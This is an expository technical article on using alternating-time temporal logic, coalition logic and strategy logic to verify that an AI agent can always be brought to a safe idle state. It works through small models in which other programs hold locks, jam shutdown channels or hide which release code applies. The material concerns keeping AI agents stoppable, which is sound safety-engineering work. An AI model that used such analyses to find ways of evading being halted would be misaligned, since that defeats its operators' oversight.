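# Verifying with strategic logics that an AI agent can always reach a safe idle state

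## Agents, moves and strategies: what a guarantee of stopping means

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what an agent or group of agents can bring about no matter what everyone else does. Computer scientists and logicians developed them for systems in which several parties act at the same time, such as processors that share a memory or voters in an election. A designer can write a requirement in such a language and use a program to check whether a model of the system meets it.

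An AI agent often shares files, locks and message queues with other software. The people responsible for the agent may want it to always have a way to reach an *idle state*, a state in which it has stopped acting and that its designers judge safe.

Issuing a stop command is one move by one agent, and whether it works also depends on what the other agents do at the same moment and afterwards. Another program may hold a lock that the agent being stopped needs in order to shut down cleanly, or may send a request that it has to finish first. An agent can therefore stop in every demonstration and still hang later, when two other agents happen to act together. An agent is guaranteed to stop only if it has a way of acting that leads to an idle state whatever the others do.

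### Moves, strategies and outcomes

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines the standard model, the *concurrent game structure*. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of states, and a list of the basic facts true in each state. In every state each player has at least one available *move*. All players choose at once, and the combination of their moves determines the next state. If player 1 has d₁ moves in some state, player 2 has d₂, and so on up to player k, that state has d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ combinations. The sum of these products over all states measures the size of the model. A *run* is an infinite sequence of states in which some combination of moves leads from each state to the next.

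A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's move for every situation it may face. *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) describes it as a conditional plan and distinguishes two kinds by the memory they need. A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the current state, while one with *perfect recall* may depend on the whole history up to that point. The distinction makes no difference for the simple goal of reaching some kind of state, at least when agents can see the full state of the system. Alur and colleagues point out that in this setting, if any strategy is certain to reach the goal, some memoryless strategy is too.

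A *coalition* is any set of agents considered as acting together, including a single agent or the empty set. Its members need not have an agreement or a common purpose. A coalition's strategy consists of one strategy for each member. Once the members of coalition A have fixed their strategies, the other agents can still act as they like, so many runs usually remain possible. The set of these runs is the *outcome* of the strategy.

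The logics use three operators from temporal logic to describe what happens along a run. Jamroga and Penczek define them in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*: X means "in the next state", F means "at some point, now or later", and G means "at every point from now on". F idle is true of a run that reaches an idle state at some point, and G idle is true of a run that stays in idle states throughout.

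The new ingredient is the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means "coalition A has a strategy that guarantees, whatever the other agents do". Written out for the goal of stopping, with out(q, s) for the set of runs that remain possible from state q when A follows strategy s:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F idle holds in q if and only if A has a strategy s such that every run in out(q, s) contains an idle state.

"There is" comes before "every", so A has to choose its strategy first, and that one strategy has to work against everything the others might do. Alur and colleagues describe the operator as a contest in which, at each round, a protagonist picks A's moves and an antagonist then picks everyone else's. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every possible run". If A contains all the agents, the operator means only "on some run", because together they control everything.

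In an example from Jamroga, two equally strong robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves clockwise; if only robot 2 pushes, it moves anticlockwise; if both push or both wait, it stays put. Together the robots can bring the carriage to any position, but neither can do so alone because the other can always prevent it. Yet robot 1 alone can keep the carriage out of position 1 forever, provided it doesn't start there, by waiting when the carriage is at position 0 and pushing when it is at position 2. An agent's ability to avoid a state therefore doesn't show that it can reach one, which is what a guarantee of stopping requires.

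Whether a formula with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is true does not depend on the motives of the agents outside A. *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga, 2015) explains that the approach treats all the remaining players as one collective adversary, however rational or irrational they may be. A guarantee of stopping must therefore hold when two routine requests arrive together, just as it must hold under a planned attack. The operator also describes what agents can do rather than what they will do, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle can be true in a system where agent a never stops, as long as it could.

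*Model checking* means deciding by exhaustive computation whether a formula holds in a given model. It covers every strategy the coalition has and every response open to the other agents, which no finite series of trial runs can do. But the result applies only to the model, which Alur and colleagues describe as a finite-state abstraction of the system, and someone has to build that abstraction correctly.

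### Three agents and three states

A small system shows how a stop command can exist and still fail. The question is whether agent a can be stopped. Two other programs, b and c, send it work. The system has three states: W, in which a is working; L, in which a is waiting on a lock; and I, the only idle state.

In W, agent a may continue or stop, while b and c may each send a new request or stay quiet. If a continues, the system stays in W. If a stops, the system moves to L if b and c both send a request in that same step, and to I otherwise. In L, agent a can only wait. Each of b and c may hold the lock or release it, and the system moves to I as soon as either releases it. In I, agent a may stay idle or resume work, and b and c have no choice to make.

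| State | Move of a | Moves of b and c | Next state | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | continue | any | W | 4 |
| W | stop | at least one stays quiet | I | 3 |
| W | stop | both send a request | L | 1 |
| L | wait | at least one releases | I | 3 |
| L | wait | both hold | L | 1 |
| I | stay | none to choose | I | 1 |
| I | resume | none to choose | W | 1 |

State W has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of moves, L has 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and I has 2, which makes 14 in all.

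Agent a cannot force the system into I from W. Its only decision in W is whether to continue or stop. If its strategy is to continue, the run W, W, W, … is possible and contains no idle state. If its strategy is to stop, b and c may both send a request, which puts the system in L, and then both hold the lock at every later step. This gives the run W, L, L, L, …, which also contains no idle state. More memory would not help a. Suppose b and c always send requests in W and always hold the lock in L. The system can then go only to W or L from W, and only to L from L, so no sequence of moves by a leads out of those two states. Hence ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is false in both W and L.

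Together, a and b can follow a joint strategy in which a stops in W, and b stays quiet in W and releases the lock in L. From either state, the system reaches I in one step, whatever c does. So ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F idle is true in every state, and the stronger ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X idle is true in W and in L. Since b and c have the same moves with the same effects, a and c together can guarantee the same.

A *blocking coalition* is a set of other agents that can together keep the agent out of every idle state. The pair {b, c} is one, because the strategy just described makes the formula ⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩G ¬idle true in W and in L, where ¬ means "not". Program b alone is not one, because a and c can together bring about idleness whatever b does, and the same goes for c. The empty coalition is not one either, since some runs reach I. So {b, c} is the only blocking coalition in this example.

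A tester might check the stop command by letting b send requests while c is quiet, and then letting c send requests while b is quiet. Agent a halts in the next step both times. The fault appears only when both programs send requests at once, so a test plan in which only one program sends requests at a time will miss it, however often it is repeated.

In L, agent a has no influence, but either b or c alone can bring it to rest by releasing the lock. In I, agent a can stay idle forever, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle is true there. Neither b nor c can make it stay idle, and in W they cannot make it stop, because a may continue working. The example concerns an agent that may be prevented from halting. To ask whether others could halt an agent that keeps working, we would put a different coalition inside the brackets.

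*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions that concurrent game models usually contain: every coalition always has some joint action available, the available actions of separate coalitions can always occur together, and a full combination of actions always has exactly one result. The example contains all three. Agent a has a move in L only because "wait" counts as one, so always having a move available does not guarantee that an agent can stop. Requests from b and c can change where a's stop command leads, but they never make it unavailable. Because each full combination of actions has only one result, a modeller who wants to allow for lost stop signals has to add another player, such as a network, whose move decides whether the signal arrives.

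### A missing guarantee without a blocker

In the example, a cannot force an idle state, and {b, c} can prevent one. The second fact always implies the first. If a had a strategy that guaranteed reaching an idle state and the other agents had one that guaranteed never reaching one, playing both strategies at once would produce a run that both reaches an idle state and never does, which is impossible.

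The converse can fail, as Alur and colleagues prove with a small two-player game. Each player has two moves, and a fact p becomes true in the next state exactly when both pick their first move or both pick their second. Player 1 cannot enforce p, because for either of its moves player 2 has one that makes p false. Player 2 cannot avoid p either, because player 1 might match its move.

The same thing can happen with stopping. Suppose an agent has two shutdown channels, and at each step another program jams one of them. The agent stops if it picks the free channel. For any fixed rule the agent follows, some sequence of jams blocks every attempt, so the agent has no guarantee of stopping. The jammer is not a blocking coalition either, because some sequence of attempts gets past any fixed rule it follows. A failed check for the agent therefore does not show that anyone can block it, and an engineer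 has to check the blocking formula separately to find out who can.

The difference depends on what each side sees before choosing. Bulling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power in a one-step game. A coalition has the first if a single joint action secures the result whatever the others do, and the second if it can answer every action of the others with one that secures the result. They show that one side can guarantee a result exactly when the other side lacks the second kind of power to prevent it. A jammer that sees which channel the agent has picked, and jams it within the same step, blocks the agent every time. In the three-state example, b and c do not need to see a's move, because sending requests and holding the lock works against both of a's moves. In games where the players take turns, the two kinds of power coincide because one side or the other always has a winning strategy,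 as Alur and colleagues recall.

### Why the older logics were not enough

The temporal logics that engineers used earlier were made for *closed systems*, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) makes claims about all runs of a system. Computation tree logic (CTL) can make claims about all runs or about some run. In state W of the example, the claim that every run reaches an idle state is false, because agent a may go on working for ever. The claim that some run reaches one is true, because a may stop while b and c are quiet. The designer cannot tell from either result whether a can count on stopping.

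Alur and colleagues argued that an *open system*, one that interacts with an environment, raises a third question, which is whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses. Knowing the possible runs is not enough to answer it. They describe two models of a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. In the first, the environment chooses y independently, while in the second it may make y depend on the new value of x. The two models have the same runs, but the environment can keep x and y equal at every step only in the second.

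Jamroga traces the wish to reason formally about ability to a 1969 paper in which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked for a program that decides what to do by inferring that a certain strategy will achieve a certain goal. Philosophers later built logics of "seeing to it that" something is the case. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the source of the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, at a conference in 1997 and published the full account in 2002. Marc Pauly reached similar ideas independently, starting from social choice theory. His *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) proposed a language, now known as coalition logic, for what a coalition can guarantee in the next state. His *Logic for Social Software* (2001) extended it to what a coalition can achieve at some later time, and used the basic logic to analyse voting procedures. Strategy logic, in which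 formulas can refer to strategies by name, came later.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the need for their logic with a real protocol, which keeps the processors' memory caches consistent in a machine called Gigamax. One requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The engineers' CTL specification required only that all the processors could always cooperate so that the processor in question would eventually read and write. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do. The three-state example would pass the CTL version of such a check, because from every state some run leads to I, but it would fail the ATL version in W.

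## How the requirement is written as a formula, and what each version says

Each reading of "the agent can always stop" has a different formula. The weakest is *cooperative possibility*, written AG EF idle in CTL, where A stands for "on every run" and E for "on some run". It is true if, from every reachable state, some run leads to an idle state. The *idle guarantee*, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, is true if agent a can force the system into an idle state from every reachable state.

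The table shows where these two and some related formulas are true in the three-state example, in which agent a is working in W, waiting on a lock in L and idle in I.

| Formula | Meaning | W | L | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF idle | idleness stays reachable if everyone helps | true | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | a can force idleness from here | false | false | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | a can preserve its ability to force idleness | false | false | true |
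| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle | a can get to a point from which it can stay idle | false | false | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | a can force idleness from every reachable state | false | false | false |

Formulas with identical rows here can still differ in other models.

### Cooperation and guarantee

AG EF idle is true in every state of the example, but the idle guarantee is false in every state because the system can always reach W, where b and c can block a. Alur and colleagues call the first kind of property "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". For a processor a in the Gigamax memory protocol, they write the engineers' requirement as AG(EF read ∧ EF write) and their own stronger requirement as AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write).

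The difference disappears in a model with a single agent, where ATL is identical to CTL. If we remove b and c from the example and let every stop command lead to I, cooperative possibility and the idle guarantee are both true in every state. A designer who models only the agent therefore cannot learn whether other programs can block it.

Alur and colleagues add that a component's guarantees still hold when engineers combine it with others. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, so does a larger system that contains it, whereas EF φ may be true of the component and false of the larger system. This assumes that the component's model already lets its environment do whatever the added parts might do. The model without b and c does not meet this condition because it leaves out the lock.

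Checking cooperative possibility is still useful. CMU SoDA's *Design-Time Computation of the Recoverability of a System* describes a project that uses CTL to find out whether a system that has broken one of its rules can return to a safe state. The project also aims to identify which recoveries need human intervention, which strategic operators can express directly. If h is a human operator, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F safe is false while ⟨⟨a, h⟩⟩F safe is true, then the agent cannot guarantee recovery alone but can with the operator's help. EF safe would also be true if recovery needed the help of every other program on the network.

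### Keeping the ability to stop

The formulas ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle differ only in the coalition at the front. The first requires that a have some way of acting that preserves its ability to stop. The second, the idle guarantee, requires that a keep that ability whatever anyone does, including a itself. In state I, a can preserve its ability by staying idle, so the first formula is true. But a may also resume work and enter W, where b and c can block it from stopping, so the idle guarantee is false. A designer who does not know which strategy a will follow needs the idle guarantee.

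Alur and colleagues' model of a railway crossing shows the same contrast. A train outside the gate chooses whether to request entry, and the controller then grants, denies or delays the request. A train with permission may enter or give up its permission. Once the train is in the gate, only the controller has a choice. It can keep the gate closed or reopen it, which puts the train outside again.

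One of their formulas for this model is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟦ctr⟧G out), where ⟦A⟧ means "coalition A cannot prevent". The formula means that whenever the train is out of the gate, the controller cannot force it in. Since the two players take turns, the train can therefore stay out whatever the controller does. The CTL formula AG(out → EG out) requires only that whenever the train is out, some run keeps it out, and does not specify whose choices produce that run.

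Suppose "out" stands for "idle". A train outside the gate can stay outside forever, so ⟨⟨train⟩⟩G⟨⟨train⟩⟩F out is true there. But ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨train⟩⟩F out is false, because the train may enter and the controller may then keep the gate closed. An agent that can decline a task but cannot drop one it has started is in the same position. The controller can get the train out from every state, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F out is true.

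### Reaching an idle state and staying there

The idle guarantee does not require the agent to stay idle, because F idle is true of any run that starts in an idle state, even if the agent is back at work one step later. Suppose a model has only the states W and I, and a's stop command always works. In I, program b may send a wake-up message that puts a back to work. The idle guarantee is true in both states, since a can always stop in the next step. But b can wake a every time it stops, so a may spend every second step working. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle is therefore false in I, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle is false in both states.

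If we add the same wake-up message to the original three-state example, a can no longer ensure that it stays idle, or that it becomes idle again after being woken. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is still true in I, because a is already idle there. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle becomes false in I, because a wake-up returns a to W, where b and c can block it.

Neither the idle guarantee nor ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle implies the other. The two-state model satisfies only the idle guarantee, and state I of the original example satisfies only ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle. A designer who wants both can require ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle, which means that from every reachable state, agent a can force the system into a state where the agent can stay idle forever.

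A specification may also require only that the agent be safe if it halts. In his 2001 thesis, Pauly distinguishes a strategy that guarantees that a game ends in a win from one that guarantees only that, if the game ends, it ends in a win. For stopping, the stronger version is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(halted ∧ safe) and the weaker one is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(halted → safe). In W, agent a satisfies the weaker version by working forever. Pauly proves that the stronger kind of guarantee always implies the weaker, and that the two are equivalent when no infinite play is possible.

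### One step at a time: coalition logic

Some agents have a *no-op*, a move that does nothing, and their designers may want it to work immediately. Coalition logic can express this requirement. Its formulas are built from basic facts, "not", "or" and the operator [C]φ, which means that coalition C can guarantee φ in the next state. Coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) explains that listing what each agent can do alone is not enough, because if one agent can bring about one state and another agent a different state, the list does not determine what happens when both act.

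If agent a has a no-op that always takes effect, idle ∨ [a]idle is true in every state, meaning that a either is idle now or can ensure that it is idle in the next state. The formula is true in every state of the model with the wake-up message. In the three-state example, it is false in W, where a stop command may lead to L, and in L, where a can only wait.

Nesting the operator covers a fixed number of steps. For instance, idle ∨ [a](idle ∨ [a]idle) means that a can guarantee reaching an idle state within two steps. An agent whose shutdown routine takes three steps fails this formula but satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle. Any fixed depth of nesting is too shallow for some longer routine, which is why Pauly extended the logic.

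In coalition logic, if agent a can guarantee φ in the next state, and a coalition without a can guarantee ψ in the next state, then together they can guarantee both. Two abilities of the same coalition do not always combine this way. For example, an agent may be able to either save its work or stop in the next step, but not do both.

### Finishing the task while keeping the option to stop

The same problem arises over longer periods, and ATL has no direct way to deal with it. In ATL, each temporal operator must have its own ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ immediately in front of it. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F done ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is therefore true if a has a strategy for each conjunct, even if no single strategy works for both.

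ATL\* removes this restriction but takes more computation to check. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F done ∧ G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle) requires a single strategy that finishes the task and keeps the agent able to stop at every point.

The two formulas differ in the following small model. In state S, agent a can wait, stop or start a data transfer. Waiting keeps it in S, and stopping leads to an idle state where it can remain. Starting the transfer leads to state D, in which the task is done but another program b decides whether a may disconnect. In S, a can finish the task by starting the transfer or keep its ability to stop by waiting, but it cannot do both, because in D it needs b's permission to disconnect. The ATL formula is therefore true in S, while the ATL\* formula is false. If we add a slower kind of transfer that completes the task without giving b any control, the ATL\* formula also becomes true.

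The ATL\* formula also requires agent a to finish the task whatever the others do, so it can fail because another program can obstruct the task, even if the agent can always stop. An engineer who gets a negative result should check ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F done and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle separately.

ATL\* can also express a response to repeated commands. An example formula from Alur and colleagues requires that either requests eventually cease or the system grants them infinitely often. Replacing requests with stop commands and grants with idle states gives ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬command ∨ GF idle). The agent must have a strategy under which it keeps returning to idle states if stop commands never cease.

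The placement of strategic operators also changes what a formula means. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩FG idle means that a has a strategy under which every run is eventually idle for good, while ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle means that a has a strategy under which every run reaches a state where a can guarantee staying idle. Suppose a is idle, but b may wake it once for a final job, after which a is idle forever. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩FG idle is true, because a ends up permanently idle whether or not b wakes it. But b may postpone the job forever, in which case a never reaches a state where it can guarantee staying idle, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨a⟩⟩G idle is false.

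### Naming the strategies

*Strategy logic* gives names to strategies, which ATL\* leaves implicit. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it for games in which two players take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, developed a more general version for any number of agents acting at the same time. It adds three expressions to the temporal operators, here with the usual logical signs in place of their brackets:

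- ∃x: there is a strategy x
- ∀x: for every strategy x
- (a, x): agent a follows strategy x

In the three-state example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle becomes ∃x∀y∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) F idle. To evaluate such a formula, we keep an *assignment*, which records the strategy that each variable and each agent currently has. ∃x φ is true if φ is true for some strategy entered for x, and ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every strategy entered for x. The expression (a, x) gives agent a the strategy recorded for x. Once every agent has a strategy, only one run is possible, and we check whether F idle is true of that run.

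Because choosing a strategy and following it are now separate steps, a formula can assume that another agent follows a known strategy. In ∃x∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) F idle, no quantifier introduces y, so we have to supply its value. If y is the strategy of staying quiet in W and releasing the lock in L, the formula is true in every state of the example, since a can stop when it is in W. If y is the strategy of always sending requests and always holding the lock, the formula is false in W and in L, because c may follow the same strategy.

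Broersen's *CTL.STIT* (2010) argues that verification often needs such assumptions. In ATL, a person counts as unable to open a door if someone on the other side might be holding it shut. Broersen calls this a very idealised kind of ability, since in practice we assume that others behave normally. The model checker Mocha lets engineers write another component's fixed behaviour into the model, but the assumption then does not appear in the formula. Broersen wanted a language that could express "if agent 1 keeps the channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement". A stopping guarantee that depends on b's strategy likewise holds only as long as b follows it, and a software update to b could end it.

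A formula can also give two agents the same strategy, which suits two copies of one program. In the example, ∃x∀y (a, x)(b, y)(c, y) F idle requires a to have one strategy that eventually reaches idle whatever strategy b and c share. This is still false in W, because b and c can block a with identical strategies by sending requests together and holding the lock together.

### Who chooses first

The order of the quantifiers matters in the earlier case, where an agent a has two shutdown channels and another program b jams one of them at each step.

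| | b jams channel 1 | b jams channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a picks channel 1 | a tries again | a is idle |
| a picks channel 2 | a is idle | a tries again |

The formula ∀y∃x (a, x)(b, y) F idle is true, because for every jamming strategy y, agent a has a strategy x that reaches the idle state. The formula ∃x∀y (a, x)(b, y) F idle is false, because for every strategy x of agent a, some jamming strategy y blocks every attempt to reach the idle state.

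Only the ∃x∀y version expresses the guarantee ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle. The ∀y∃x version means only that b is not a blocking coalition, so b cannot reliably block the agent. An engineer who writes the quantifiers in the wrong order will prove this weaker claim and may mistake it for proof that the agent can reliably stop. An agent that picks its channel at random may do better than any fixed rule, but measuring how much better requires probabilities.

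When ∃x comes after ∀y, the choice of x may depend on the whole of y, including what b would do in situations that never arise. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) gives an example in which a player's move after one sequence of states depends on what an opponent's strategy prescribes after a different sequence. This kind of dependence may be unrealistic. A stricter reading lets a move depend only on what the strategies introduced earlier in the formula prescribe along the current history. The ∀y∃x formula for the two channels is true even on this reading, because a may still respond to the jam that b chooses at the same moment. The formula therefore describes an agent that learns which channel is jammed before it picks one.

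Some questions about agents with their own goals also need named strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes that ATL\* cannot express this. Mogavero and colleagues write it in strategy logic as the condition that every agent that could reach its goal by switching strategies already reaches it. They show that a repeated game of paper, rock and scissors has no such equilibrium when players use fixed strategies. The two-channel game has none either if b's goal is to keep a from ever being idle. Whenever a would get through, b could switch to a strategy that jams it, and whenever a would be jammed for ever, a could switch to a clear channel.

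Where equilibria exist, a designer can check whether the agent stops in at least one of them. A positive result is much weaker than the idle guarantee, because it applies only to agents that have the stated goals and keep to the equilibrium.

### Whether a strategy binds the agent

When one strategic operator is nested inside another, as in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, agent a chooses a strategy for the outer operator and may then abandon it and choose another for the inner operator. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, call ATL's strategies *revocable* and compare them with *irrevocable* strategies, which an agent must follow forever.

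In one example, an agent starts without a shared resource. It can keep waiting or take the resource. If it takes the resource, the agent holds it for one step and then permanently loses access. In ATL, the agent has a strategy that guarantees it can always obtain the resource in the next step. The strategy is to wait forever, because taking the resource would end that ability. If strategies are irrevocable, the claim is false, because an agent bound to wait cannot take the resource.

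If an agent acts alone and can continue or stop at each step, the ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(working ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle) is true while it works, because it can work for ever and still be able to stop at any time. With irrevocable strategies the formula is false, because a strategy of working for ever never leads to an idle state and a strategy that stops makes "working" false. ATL's revocable reading suits an option to stop that the agent keeps in reserve, and the ATL\* formula for finishing a task also relies on it.

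The idle guarantee means the same under both readings because its outer coalition is empty, so no agent is already bound to a strategy when agent a chooses how to stop.

Ågotnes and colleagues point out that irrevocable strategies suit a finished controller, since the controller is such a strategy. The same applies to an agent whose program no longer changes. A model may allow the agent to stop, but that ability has no practical use if its program never makes it stop. An engineer can check this by fixing agent a's moves to those of its program and asking whether an operator h can force an idle state, written ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F idle. The result then depends on how the program responds to the operator's stop command.

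Memory matters more when an agent is bound to its strategy. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(working ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X idle) holds in the working state, because the single agent can work for one more step and then stop. An agent bound to a memoryless strategy cannot do this, because it is in the same state both times and must make the same move. An agent bound to a strategy with memory can continue once and then stop. Ågotnes and colleagues also prove that irrevocable strategies can distinguish two models that ATL cannot, where one model merges two equivalent states of the other. A memoryless strategy can make only one choice in the merged state, instead of one in each of the original two.

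### Refraining from action

Philosophers of action use *refraining* to mean inactivity by choice, as opposed to inactivity because the agent has no alternative. Paul McNamara describes two analyses of refraining in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing*. In the first, an agent refrains from bringing about a result if it brings it about that it does not do so. In the second, which goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), an agent refrains if it is able to bring about the result but does not. The two analyses are equivalent in some formal systems.

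Both analyses distinguish refraining from mere inaction. For example, no agent brings about a truth of logic, but this is not refraining, because it does not depend on anything the agent does.

In state L, agent a's only move is to wait, so by von Wright's analysis it is inactive but does not refrain from working. In state I it can resume work, so it refrains if it stays idle. ATL can express the ability that refraining requires. The formula idle ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X working is true in I but would be false in a state labelled "idle" where someone had cut off a's power.

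ATL cannot express the other half, that a is not using its ability. The formula has the same truth value in I whether a is about to stay or about to resume work. Broersen extends ATL by evaluating formulas at a state together with a particular history and the strategies that the agents are currently following. His operator for "strategically seeing to it that" can then describe what an agent is doing as well as what it could do. With this operator, a refrains from resuming work if it could see to it that it works next but is not now doing so.

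For halting an agent safely, it may not matter whether the agent is unable to act or is able to act but doesn't. An operator may even prefer an agent that cannot restart itself. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G idle means that the agent stays idle whatever anyone does. If the agent should be able to act but refrain, the specification has to include that ability as well as the label "idle".

### Whether the idle state is safe

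None of these formulas can establish that an idle state is safe, because the modeller chooses which states to label "idle" and verification does not check that choice. If the labels are wrong, a proof can be correct without showing that the agent can always reach a safe state.

Suppose a self-driving vehicle, a, can be driving in a lane, stopped in the lane or stopped on the shoulder. It can brake to a halt in the lane in one step, but it can reach the shoulder only if the other traffic, b, leaves a gap. Once stopped, it can stay where it is or drive on. Even with the same states, moves and formula, whether the idle guarantee is true depends on which states the modeller labels "idle". If the modeller labels both stopped states "idle", the guarantee is true, because the vehicle can always brake. If only the shoulder counts as idle, the guarantee is false, because the other traffic can keep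 the vehicle from ever getting a gap.

The modeller can expose the mistake by adding a crash state and allowing b to run into a vehicle that has stopped in the lane. The requirement then becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬crash → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(stopped ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬crash)), which means that whenever the vehicle has not crashed, it must be able to reach a stopped state from which it can guarantee that no crash follows. Stopping in the lane no longer meets the requirement, because the vehicle cannot prevent a collision there. The requirement fails while the vehicle is driving, since b can keep it from reaching the shoulder.

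The longer formula still relies on labels, but "stopped" and "crash" are easier to check against the world than "safe". It also covers only the dangers the modeller included. If the model has no state for a flooded shoulder, the formula will still be true of a vehicle that stops in the water.

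## When the agent cannot see the whole situation

In ATL's original semantics, an agent's strategy may depend on the full state of the system, including facts the agent cannot observe. A real program can usually read its own variables and the messages it has received, but not other programs' memory. A check based on the original semantics may therefore find a strategy for stopping that the agent could not follow because it depends on information the agent doesn't have.

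A model can represent what each agent sees with an *indistinguishability relation*, which links two states if the agent observes the same things in both. Jamroga adds the usual condition that linked states offer the agent the same moves, since the agent could otherwise tell them apart by their available moves. A *uniform strategy* picks the same move in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

### Two locks and two release codes

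Suppose another program, b, takes one of two locks, and agent a must enter a release code before it can stop. The system starts in S and moves to L1 if b takes lock 1 or to L2 if b takes lock 2. The right code leads to the idle state I, where a can remain, and the wrong code leads to a dead end, D, where a hangs forever. Agent a cannot tell L1 from L2.

| State | a enters code 1 | a enters code 2 |
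|---|---|---|
| L1 | I | D |
| L2 | D | I |

An agent that could see the whole state would enter code 1 in L1 and code 2 in L2, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in S, L1 and L2 under the original semantics. A uniform strategy, however, has to use the same code in L1 and L2. Agent b can defeat it by taking the lock that this code does not open, so the uniform check fails in S. It also fails in L1 and L2 if, as is usual, the strategy has to work from every state that a considers possible.

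The idle guarantee does not hold in this model even if agent a can see the whole situation, because a may enter the wrong code. The comparison concerns only whether a can stop from a given state.

The example follows what Jamroga calls Schobbens' robber, who must open a vault without knowing its one-digit code and sets off the alarm by entering a wrong digit. Jamroga uses it to show that adding a knowledge operator to the formula does not solve the problem. In S, agent a knows which state it is in, and the original semantics makes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle true there, so K⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is also true, where K means "agent a knows that". *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) reports the same oddity in a game where a player called the demon cannot tell which of two places a runner has reached. Under the original semantics, the demon knows that it can reach its goal, even though it cannot reach that goal when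 its strategies have to be uniform.

The check that assumes an all-seeing agent is still useful when it fails. If an all-seeing agent cannot force an idle state, an agent that sees less cannot either, because every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the original sense.

### What the agent remembers

Now suppose that a sees b take the lock. We add two states. In T1, between S and L1, a sees b take lock 1. In T2, between S and L2, a sees b take lock 2. L1 and L2 still look the same to a.

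An agent with perfect recall can use its earlier observations. Two histories are indistinguishable to it if they have the same length and look the same to it at every step. The histories S, T1, L1 and S, T2, L2 look different to a at the second step, so a can enter the code for the lock it saw. A memoryless agent has only its current observation, which is the same in L1 and L2, so it must use the same code in both.

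Researchers label each of the four combinations of information and memory with two letters. A capital I stands for perfect information and a small i for imperfect information, while R stands for perfect recall and r for none. The table shows whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in S.

| Type | What a sees | What a remembers | Lock taken out of a's sight | Lock taken in a's sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | everything | everything | true | true |
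| Ir | everything | nothing | true | true |
| iR | part | everything it observed | false | true |
| ir | part | nothing | false | false |

A memoryless agent that sees b take the lock cannot guarantee stopping from S, but it can from T1 and from T2. In T1 it can adopt the strategy "always enter code 1", and in T2 the strategy "always enter code 2". Since every run from S goes through T1 or T2, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in S although ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is false there. The nested formula lets a choose a new strategy after seeing b take the lock, and this choice takes the place of memory. An engineer who relies on the nested formula must make sure that the running agent stores the choice.

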